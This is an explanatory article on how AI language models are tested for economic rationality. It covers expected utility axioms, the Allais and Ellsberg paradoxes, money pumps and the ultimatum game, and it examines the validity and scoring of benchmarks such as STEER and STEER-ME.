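# Economic rationality benchmarks for AI systems and what passing them shows

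## Economic rationality and the attempt to test AI systems for it

Economic rationality is the standard by which economists and decision theorists judge choices. An economically rational agent has consistent preferences and chooses the available option that best satisfies them. The standard does not cover what the agent should want, so someone who gives half their salary to charity can meet it as fully as a miser. Since at least 2022, researchers have applied this standard to AI systems, mostly language models, using benchmarks, which are sets of scored tasks. In these tasks, a system chooses between gambles, divides budgets or solves puzzles that people often get wrong.

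### Preferences, utility and lotteries

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. A utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Decision theorists call an option a lottery if it yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Buying house insurance and going out without a coat are both lotteries in this sense.

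In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker most prefers staying dry with free hands (utility 10), then carrying the umbrella (5), then getting wet (0).

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
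| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The last column gives each option's expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4. Under expected utility theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, so this walker should take the umbrella.

The size of the numbers matters as well as their order. Suppose a second walker finds umbrellas more of a nuisance and values the same outcomes at 8, 4 and 2. The ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected value of (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 8) = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so the second walker should leave it at home. Both walkers are rational, and an observer who knows only the weather forecast cannot say that either is wrong.

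Even when the options are sums of money, the right choice can depend on who is choosing. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli considered a ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing, for an average payout of 10,000 ducats. He thought it sensible for a rich man to pay 9,000 for the ticket and foolish for a pauper, because each extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. A test question about cash gambles therefore has a single right answer only if one option is better for everybody, or if the question writer has decided how much each extra unit of money is worth to the chooser.

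### How people should choose and how they do

A normative theory is about how agents ought to choose, and a descriptive theory is about how people do choose. Economists have used expected utility theory in both roles, and in the descriptive one it has fared badly. The best-known trouble comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, whose 1953 examples the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) sets out. They involve two separate choices:

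- $1 million for certain, or a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise in either case.

Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No assignment of utilities can produce that pair of answers. In each choice, both options include an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Without that shared part, both choices are between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers one option in the first choice must therefore prefer the corresponding option in the second. In an experiment that Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky reported in 1974, 17 of 29 subjects gave the inconsistent pair.

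Results like this count against expected utility theory as a description of how people choose, but they do not settle whether people ought to follow it, just as common mistakes in long division do not count against arithmetic. Expected utility is still the prevailing normative theory, although critics have challenged its handling of infinite values, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, covers these four challenges.

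An AI system that reproduces Allais's pattern is not choosing rationally, but it is imitating people successfully. That may suit a researcher who wants a stand-in for human survey respondents, but probably not someone who wants help with a pension.

### Language models, agents and the decisions people give them

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that is trained on text and answers prompts. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt what they do next. Engineers build an agent from a language model by wrapping the model in a program called a harness. The harness prompts the model, carries out the action the model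 selects (a web search, say), returns the result and repeats these steps until the task is done, so nobody has to direct each step.

AI systems are attractive for choices such as which laptop or fund to buy because they can read and compare a lot of text quickly and cheaply. Van Duijn and colleagues name medicine, logistics and finance among the fields where agents assist people, and they treat shopping and trading assistants separately. Forecasts and stock orders closely fit expected-utility theory. A probabilistic forecast gives the probabilities used to weight outcomes in an expected-utility calculation, and a person who orders a stock is paying for a lottery, the theory's term for a set of possible outcomes with probabilities attached.

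Shopping gives a fair idea of how much people delegate to AI. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that by November 2026, 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction. OpenAI had just introduced a "Wallet" that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. Some retailers accept such agents, while others, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

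Other people want advice but make the decision themselves. Alexander and Kling (2026) point out in *Validity Without Ground Truth* that a growing share of what people ask language models has no correct answer to check against, such as whether a purchase is worth its price or a ballot measure is worth its cost. Since nobody can grade such advice against the truth, one reason to use the theory of rational choice is that it at least limits which answers to different questions are consistent with each other.

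### The tests and where they came from

Researchers use three kinds of test. An answer-key test compares each response with an answer fixed in advance. The umbrella question could be marked this way once the utilities are given. A consistency test compares a system's responses with one another, so it needs no correct answers. Allais's two choices would work here, since either answer to each is acceptable and only certain combinations are not. A bias test adapts an experiment in which people systematically departed from rational choice. The kinds overlap, and Allais's problem can also be used as a bias test.

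All three kinds of test are older than language models. Consistency tests come from revealed preference theory, which is used to check whether any stable set of preferences could explain what people buy. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traces their history from the economists Paul Samuelson (1938) and Sydney Afriat (1967) to laboratory studies of adults, children, monkeys, rats and pigeons. Bias tests come from the work that followed Allais, above all the experiments of Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman from the 1970s on. Answer-key tests have the format of an ordinary exam, with questions taken from the normative theory.

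In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve classic puzzles from psychology. The model answered six correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six. Because they suspected that the puzzles had appeared in GPT-3's training text, they also gave it more than 13,000 choices between gambles. The largest version did better than chance but worse than people, and the three smaller versions did no better than chance.

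Consistency tests followed in 2023, when Chen and colleagues checked how a later OpenAI model divided budgets between goods. *STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on a large exam with an answer key. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range, combining questionnaires, puzzles and games from six areas, including psychology, economics and game theory.

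### Reliability and validity

A driving theory test illustrates what can go wrong with a score. It is a written exam that is cheap to run, and the authorities use it to help decide who can be trusted to drive.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. A learner who takes two equivalent versions of the theory test on successive days, without studying in between, should get about the same mark. Part of this check is easy with a language model, because a researcher can ask the same question many times. But Alexander and Kling point out that a company can replace the model behind a product name, so that a later run under that name tests a different system. Human candidates do not present this problem. Wording can also affect the result. Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 solved a well-known logic puzzle about four cards but got it wrong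 when they listed the same cards in a different order.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named for. A driving theory test should measure knowledge of the rules of the road, but if candidates can memorise the published question bank, it may very reliably measure memory instead. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Rationality is such a quantity, and its boundaries are debatable. The benchmark of Zhou and colleagues includes gambles, logic problems, an auction and a questionnaire on which a model rates its own inclination to think hard. A model could do well on one of these and badly on another, and it is not obvious which result should count as a measure of its rationality.

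Weak construct validity is common in AI testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In one of the paper's examples, maths exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

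That example involves predictive validity, the degree to which a test score forecasts performance outside the test. A driving theory test has it if learners with high marks go on to have fewer accidents. An AI benchmark has it if the score predicts performance in real use, which is how *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines the term. Evidence for one kind of validity does not establish another. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined benchmarks built to resemble paid professional work, and a test of how the scores group together and a test of what they predict gave opposite results for the same benchmarks.

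Alexander and Kling asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at various annual tax costs. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the older models, recommended a yes vote all 600 times, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. This is a clear failure, because support should fall as the cost rises. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every check of this sort that the study could score. Yet at that income, the values implied by their advice averaged about four and six times what human respondents had been willing to pay. The human figures may not be correct either, so the gap does not prove the models wrong. But two advisers can both be coherent and still disagree widely about what a household should spend, and coherence checks cannot determine which one to follow.

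### Does a high score justify trust?

Raman and colleagues built STEER to help decide whether a language-model agent is "reliable enough to be trusted". They argued that this decision requires a way to assess the agent's economic rationality, and they offered their benchmark as one. The central question about all these tests is whether a high score justifies that trust.

A benchmark can expose faults that make a system a poor candidate for handling anyone's money, such as being unable to work out an expected utility or reversing its preferences when nothing relevant has changed, before they cost anyone money. It is less clear what the absence of these faults shows. A typical STEER question describes the situation and lists the candidate answers, exactly one of which is correct. The agents in Visa's trial, however, had to find out what the shopper wanted before they could choose well. Wahba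 reports that many bought the wrong thing because they misread the shopper's preferences or did not know what to ask, such as whether a television had to work for gaming.

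## Which choices count as rational

The usual standard for rational choice is a set of four conditions on preferences between lotteries, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and this example can illustrate all four conditions. Below, L, M and N stand for any lotteries, and an outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery with one prize.

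- Completeness: the agent considers L at least as good as M, or M at least as good as L. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. The traveller can compare any two trips, including trips that depend on a coin toss.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. The traveller must like Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and a lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. For the traveller, Bangkok might be exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam.
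- Independence: for any probability p above 0, L is at least as good as M if and only if a p chance of L, with N otherwise, is at least as good as a p chance of M, with N otherwise. Since the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home must also beat a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions exactly when the agent can be described as maximising expected utility under some assignment of utilities. A result of this form is called a representation theorem. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. A scale from 1 to 5 would work equally well, with Bangkok at 4, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. The theorem describes the agent's choices but doesn't prove that the agent has goals.

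Continuity is the hardest of the four to test. Many people say they would not risk death for $10 at any odds, yet they cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity conditions rule nothing out when the collection of options is finite. A tester who tries a hundred values of the probability p may have missed the one that satisfies the condition, so any continuity test that a model can fail must rely on a further assumption.

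### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money by following their own preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of a job candidate in 1955 and a corrupt dean with three contracts:

- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only $500. But the candidate also prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for rank. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. The candidate ends up with A again and is $60 poorer, even though each trade was an improvement by their own preferences.

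The standard reply is that a candidate who knows which offers are coming can look ahead. They would swap B for A at the last offer, so accepting the second would leave them with A and $60 poorer. They would rather stop at C, so they make the first trade and refuse the second. The pump fails because they finish with C for $20, which they prefer to the contract they started with.

Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers, all of which the candidate knows in advance. The candidate again holds A.

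1. The dean offers to let the candidate keep A for $20, with no further offers.
2. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B, again with no further offers.
3. If the candidate refuses that too, the dean offers to swap A for C.

At the third offer the candidate would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. So the first offer is a choice between B and paying $20 to keep A. If they prefer A to B by more than $20, they pay. They could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer, but they would not refuse the later ones because their preferences are cyclic.

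Earlier money pumps against agents with foresight required an agent to trust its own future rationality even after it had acted irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, by Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, avoids this weakness with a series of three offers that ends once the agent pays. The argument still assumes that what it is rational to do next depends only on the options ahead. Some philosophers reject this and hold that a resolute agent can make a plan and stick to it, in this case by refusing all three offers.

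There are also direct objections to transitivity. Larry Temkin argues that different features can matter in different comparisons. If a buyer compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty, the resulting preferences might not form a consistent order. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means. Most decision theorists accept the axiom. Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps for completeness and independence too, but only something close to a money pump for continuity.

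### Two conditions with one name

"Independence" has two meanings in the theory of choice, so anyone reading a model's independence score needs to know which one the test used. Von Neumann–Morgenstern independence, the axiom above, requires that the preference between two options not reverse when each is combined with the same third lottery in the same proportions.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns choices from menus and does not involve probabilities. If an agent chooses A when only A and B are available, adding C must not lead the agent to choose B. A diner violates this condition by ordering apple pie over blueberry, then switching to blueberry after hearing that cherry is also available.

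An agent can meet either condition and break the other. People who make Allais's pair of choices violate von Neumann–Morgenstern independence, but they may still have one fixed ranking of all the lotteries, and anyone who always takes the highest-ranked item on a menu satisfies the menu condition. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine breaks the menu condition, even though the choice involves no lotteries.

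A choice can appear to violate the menu condition and still be rational. A polite guest may leave the last biscuit on the plate but take that same biscuit if there is a second one beside it. In defending transitivity, Broome gives a general answer to such cases: if the context changes what the agent is choosing, the description should mention it, and otherwise the context makes no difference. The guest's violation is only apparent because taking the last biscuit is a different act from taking one of two.

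### Risk aversion and the Allais choices

The axioms don't require an agent to take the bet with the highest average payout. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the dollars it wins. A guaranteed $100 has a utility of 10, while a coin toss for $250 or nothing has an expected utility of about 7.9, even though it pays $125 on average. The agent takes the $100 and still satisfies all four axioms.

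This agent is cautious because each extra dollar is worth less to it, which was Bernoulli's explanation. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this explanation fails for small bets. Suppose someone would refuse a coin toss to lose $100 or win $110 at any level of wealth, and their next $110 is worth 110 units of utility. Their refusals imply that each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the one before, so even an unlimited gain adds no more than 110 × 11 = 1,210 units. Each $110 they lose is worth at least 1.1 times as much as the $110 above it, so a $1,000 loss takes away more than 1,600 units. If this person maximises expected utility, they must refuse a coin toss to lose $1,000 or win any sum, even a trillion dollars.

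The philosopher Lara Buchak concludes that there is a second, legitimate kind of risk aversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy both cups equally but cares more about being sure of some coffee. Expected utility theory has to describe both drinkers the same way, by giving the second cup a lower utility than the first.

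Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which gives little weight to unlikely improvements. The table applies both rules to Allais's lotteries, with utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

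| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| First choice: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| Second choice: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| Second choice: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Like many people, the cautious agent takes the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. These choices violate independence, but Buchak holds that they are rational.

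Defenders of the axiom reply that such an agent cannot keep to its own plans. For example, one ticket is drawn from 100, of which 89 pay $1 million at once. If one of the other 11 is drawn, the agent chooses between $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, Buchak's agent plans to take the safe million, because that plan is worth 1 and the plan to gamble is worth 0.9901. But if one of the 11 tickets comes up, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so the agent gambles after all. It would even pay beforehand to have the option to gamble removed. An expected-utility maximiser would rank the two options the same way before and after the draw.

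Other theorists, including Broome, keep the axiom and defend the choices as rational. They argue that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than winning nothing when there was no certain million to turn down, because it brings regret. Once the description of the lottery includes that regret, the two choices no longer conflict. But redescribing outcomes this way can excuse almost any violation of any axiom, and a theory that no choice could violate can't distinguish rational choices from irrational ones. Anyone who builds a test therefore has to decide which outcomes count as the same.

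### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's subjects knew all the probabilities, but in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which people know only some of them. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. When a correct bet on the color of a drawn ball wins $100, most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

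No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. Preferring red to black implies that black has a probability below 1/3. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black has a probability above 1/3, because yellow is in both options.

The relevant axiom is the sure-thing principle, which serves as the independence axiom in Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice without given probabilities. If two bets pay the same amount in some event, changing that amount must not change the preference between them. Here that event is yellow, which pays nothing in the first pair of bets and $100 in the second. The pairs are otherwise identical.

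In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule that permits the common answer. An agent following the rule considers every probability compatible with the evidence and ranks each bet by its lowest expected utility. If winning is worth 1, the bet on red has a minimum of 1/3 and the bet on black has a minimum of 0, because there may be no black balls. "Black or yellow" is worth exactly 2/3, while "red or yellow" might be worth only 1/3. The agent therefore picks red and then "black or yellow".

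Critics usually object that this rule is too pessimistic because it considers only the worst case. Some go further and deny that unknown odds are a practical reason to avoid a bet. Like Buchak's agent, agents with imprecise probabilities can do badly over a series of choices. Still, it seems sensible to bet at even odds on a tennis match between players known to be equal, and to decline the same bet on two players one knows nothing about.

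*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, closely followed average payouts when the probabilities were given. But it showed substantial aversion to unknown odds when offered a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and an equivalent one with unknown odds. That choice alone isn't irrational, because the model might be treating the unknown odds as worse than even. Ruling out that explanation requires a pair of choices like Ellsberg's.

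### Options that resist ranking

Someone may have no preference between a career in the army and a career as a priest. If the army salary rose slightly, an indifferent person would choose the army, but many people would remain undecided. If these people were indifferent in both comparisons, transitivity would make them indifferent between the two army salaries, but they prefer the higher one. The better explanation is that they do not rank the two careers, which violates completeness.

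Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how to describe a person who cannot rank some options by using several utility functions instead of one. Suppose one function gives the army 10, the better-paid army 11 and the priesthood 5, while another gives them 5, 6 and 10. Both functions rank the better-paid army job above the ordinary one, but only the second ranks the priesthood above them. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that the person may choose any option that scores highest on at least one function. Ruth Chang instead argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

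Defenders of completeness have two main replies. The first is that there is always a fact about which career is better for this person, who just doesn't know it and should treat it like any other uncertainty. The second is that the person can fall into a money pump. Since they prefer neither option in each swap, they may trade the better-paid army job for the priesthood and later trade the priesthood for the ordinary army job, ending with less than they had. But their preferences only permit these trades, so they can refuse the second if they remember the first.

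This dispute affects how a test treats an undecided model. Many economists define preference as whatever an agent chooses, so completeness holds automatically because the agent has to choose something. A test that forces a choice guarantees completeness in the same way. Several prompts from Tak and colleagues let the model answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent", but include no answer for a model that cannot rank the two options.

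### Selfish and generous splits

The axioms do not require self-interest, since an outcome can include what other people receive. They also do not rule out bad aims. Andrews notes that a model could satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still have beliefs and values that "could be terrible".

The ultimatum game shows how much this leaves open. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. If both players care only about money and each knows this about the other, the proposer offers next to nothing and the responder accepts. Human proposers typically offer 40–50% of the sum.

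*How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six models in both roles, with stakes from $10 to $10,000. The models either played for themselves or advised a person, and their opponent was either a human or another AI.

| Model | Average offer | Average minimum it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
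| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

The averages combine very different offers. By the study's estimates, Llama 3.3 offered another AI about 92% of a $10 stake when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person.

No single offer in this range breaks an axiom. A proposer who values the other player's gain can rationally give most of the money away, and a selfish one can rationally make a large offer if it expects the responder to refuse a small one. In one reply, Mistral advised keeping $1 and offering $9 to raise the chance of getting something. This can maximize average earnings only if the responder is at least five times as likely to accept $9 as $5. But an agent that cares only about getting something, regardless of how much, would follow the advice and have consistent preferences.

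Araujo and Uhlig conclude from the models' explanations that the generous offers reflect the risk of refusal, but that may not hold for all models. A model that made generous offers for this reason would offer less if the recipient could not refuse. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, compared the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse. Only five of their ten models offered more when refusal was possible.

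GPT-5 mini came closest to the textbook answer, which is to make the smallest offer, but it would have done badly against people. When it advised one person playing another, it suggested offering about 3.5% on average. Araujo and Uhlig assumed that a human responder refuses anything below 25%, in which case this advice gave up about 92% of what the proposer could have earned. A benchmark that marks the smallest offer as correct assumes that the responder cares only about money, but human responders often refuse low offers.

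The extreme offers may also be due to the models in this study, five of which were small enough to run on a laptop. *Is AI Becoming More Human* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, and each chatbot's average offer was between 30% and 47%.

Some of the models' explanations were wrong regardless of the models' preferences. A few called the game zero-sum, although a refusal leaves both players with nothing. Others cited tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, although this game has only one round. Araujo and Uhlig also count it as an error to call a generous split a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player could gain by changing alone. Strictly, any split can be one if the responder's strategy is to refuse anything less. To rule out generous splits between selfish players, the theory must also assume that the responder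 would never carry out such a threat.

### Three grades of standard

An agent that fails a test can defend itself better under some standards than others. It has almost no defence for being logically inconsistent. An agent that gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 is wrong whatever its goals are. It is also open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to it but together lose it money whatever happens. Miscalculating an expected utility from stated numbers is just as hard to defend. Violating transitivity is nearly as hard to defend, and the main reason for doubt is Temkin's objection.

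A contested axiom is a weaker basis for criticism. Completeness, von Neumann–Morgenstern independence and the sure-thing principle all have serious critics. A test can show that a model violates independence, but calling the model irrational for that means siding with Savage against Allais and Buchak.

The weakest grade is a convention the test's author has chosen, such as that more money is always better, that the agent should be neutral about risk or that other people's payoffs do not count. An answer-key test such as STEER needs such conventions wherever the axioms allow several answers. They are harmless if the question states them. A model told to maximise its own average winnings, against a responder who accepts any positive sum, makes a mistake if it offers $9 out of $10. Without those instructions, the same offer may be rational.

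## Tests with an answer key

A test with an answer key needs questions that have one right answer, and the expected-utility axioms alone supply few of them. STEER, by Raman and colleagues, deals with this in three ways. Where the theory gives a clear recommendation, STEER tests for it directly. Where the theory does not, STEER may specify the required behaviour, for example by asking for a Nash equilibrium strategy. Where the axioms still allow several answers, STEER adds a convention that picks one.

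### How STEER works

Raman and colleagues divided rational choice into 64 "elements", which are skills that a test can measure separately. They sorted the elements into four settings:

- Foundations: arithmetic, optimisation, probability, logic and reasoning about what other people believe.
- Decisions by one agent: following the axioms, maximising expected utility and avoiding biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, which is carrying on with a project because of money already spent.
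- Decisions among several agents: games in which the best move depends on what others do.
- Decisions on behalf of others: combining the preferences of a group, as in an election, and designing rules for other people to follow, as in an auction.

They produced questions for 49 of the 64 elements, and a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, did most of the writing:

1. The researchers write instructions for one type of question, along with an example. The instructions might require every outcome to have a probability.
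2. They send these to GPT-4 Turbo again and again, and it returns new questions of the same type.
3. A program discards any question with the wrong format.
4. Two people check a sample of the rest.

In the example for the sunk cost fallacy, the manager of an unfinished factory learns that its projected value has fallen and must decide whether to complete it. The model turned this into a story about a software company whose competitor has just released a rival product. Both versions have blanks where the numbers go, so one story can produce many questions. The correct answer depends only on what finishing would cost and bring in, so the money already spent makes no difference. If finishing the software would cost another $4 million and bring in $3 million, the company should abandon it, but if finishing would cost only $2 million, the company should carry on.

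This process produced 24,500 multiple-choice questions, an average of 500 per element. The checkers read a tenth of them and accepted 98.54% of those. If the other 22,050 are equally good, about 320 of them are faulty, too few to change a model's overall score much.

Each question has a domain, such as job offers or medicine, and a difficulty grade of up to 13. Raman and colleagues admit that the grades are "somewhat arbitrary". They also drew a dependency graph showing which simpler elements each advanced one relies on. One advanced element is solving a game by repeatedly ruling out moves that are never worth making. This requires a player to read a table of payoffs, find the best reply to a given move and recognise when one move is always worse than another.

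### One question, from text to score

In a Grade 3 question on expected utility, the model must choose between two jobs "to maximize your expected salary". Job P pays $82,500 a year. Job Q pays $75,000 and has a 50% chance of a $20,000 bonus. Job Q's expected salary is 75,000 + (0.5 × 20,000) = $85,000, so it is the right answer. A model that picks it gets the mark regardless of its reasoning.

Exact-match accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. Guessing earns about 50% on questions with two options and 25% on questions with four, so Raman and colleagues also report a normalised accuracy that is meant to allow for this. They define it as:

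(accuracy − accuracy of guessing) ÷ accuracy of guessing

They say that the result always falls between −1 and 1, but that is true only for questions with two options. With four options, a perfect score comes out as (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.25 = 3. The formula is probably a slip. Raman and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.33 as closing a third of the gap between guessing and perfect answers, which fits a different formula:

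(accuracy − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (1 − accuracy of guessing)

Under the second formula, guessing scores 0 on average and a perfect performance scores 1, regardless of the number of options. The lowest possible score is −1 with two options and −1/3 with four. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up benchmark, gives one point for each right answer and deducts 1/(k − 1) for each wrong one, where k is the number of options. Averaged over the questions, this produces the same scores as the second formula.

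STEER has three other measures:

- Calibration error shows whether a model's confidence matches its results. The test sorts answers into ten bins by the probability the model gave its chosen option, then compares the average probability in each bin with the share of answers that were right. If a model is 90% confident on a set of questions and gets 60% of them right, the gap is 0.3. The final figure is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.
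- Domain robustness is the model's accuracy in its worst domain. A model with 90% on job offers and 55% on medicine gets 55%.
- Dependency robustness compares an advanced element with the simpler ones beneath it and adds up the shortfalls. Suppose a model scores 0.7 on finding the best reply, 0.5 on maximising utility and 0.9 on arithmetic. The total is 0.2, because only utility falls short of the advanced element. Zero is the best result, but a model can also get zero by doing so badly on the advanced element that nothing beneath it is worse.

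The user chooses the elements, domains, grades and measure, and the resulting averages make up a "STEER report card". The same model can look very different on a card for the easy grades and a card for the hard ones.

### The 2024 results

The models that Raman and colleagues tested are all obsolete now. These are some of their overall scores:

| Model | Exact-match accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
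|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.6% | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.7% | 0.31 |
| Llama-2 70B | 41.7% | 0.29 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 35.7% | 0.13 |
| Llama 13B | 20.5% | −0.27 |
| Llama-2 7B | 9.1% | −0.43 |

GPT-4 Turbo closed about three quarters of the gap between guessing and perfect answers on the easiest questions, and about half of it at Grades 3 and 4. From Grade 9 up, it did about as well as guessing. It did slightly worse than guessing (−0.12) at finding the best reply to a known move in a game. That task only requires comparing a few payoffs once the model has found the right part of the table.

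The two columns of scores are hard to reconcile. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy is 22 percentage points higher than Llama-2 70B's, but its normalised accuracy is only 0.04 higher. Under either formula, the gap in normalised accuracy should be more than 0.22 unless Llama-2 was far better on some elements, which seems unlikely because GPT-4 Turbo won nearly all of its head-to-head comparisons. The exact-match figures are safer to rely on because they do not depend on a formula.

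Llama-2 7B scored worse than random guessing. Small models sometimes give an answer that is not one of the options, which is a failure to follow the format and only weak evidence about their economic reasoning. STEER-ME prevents this by considering only the probabilities that a model assigns to the valid answer letters.

The prompt also made a large difference to scores. One element tests whether a model avoids the certainty effect, the tendency to give too much weight to a sure gain, which may explain Allais's results. GPT-4 Turbo's normalised accuracy on this element rose from 0.08 to 0.51 when the prompt told the model to explain its reasoning. Raman and colleagues therefore treat their scores as lower bounds on what each model can do.

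The dependency graph helped check the test. It treats ruling out bad moves as a prerequisite for finding Nash equilibria, yet models did better at finding equilibria. Raman and colleagues concluded that their equilibrium questions included too few games that a player can solve by ruling out moves.

### STEER-ME and the help that options give

STEER covers little about ordinary markets, where each buyer or seller is too small to affect the price. A small farm choosing between wheat and corn, for instance, takes the price of both as given. STEER-ME lists 58 elements for this part of economics, such as dividing a budget between goods, choosing how much to produce and working out what a monopoly costs society. As with STEER, only some of the elements have questions. The paper gives the number that do as 30, 35 and 37 in different places.

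The method for writing questions is more careful than STEER's. People write the first templates, and GPT-4o adapts them to as many as ten domains and five perspectives, such as first person and second person. The researchers check each template after GPT-4o moves it to a new domain. A program then fills in random numbers and calculates the answer, so the answer key does not depend on a language model's arithmetic. Because the program can produce new questions at any time, a model is less likely to have seen them in training.

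GPT-4 Turbo had come first on STEER, a test it had largely written, so Raman and colleagues checked whether models score better on questions they wrote themselves. They used the same system to have Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new questions for three STEER-ME elements, and the scores of the models they compared did not change significantly.

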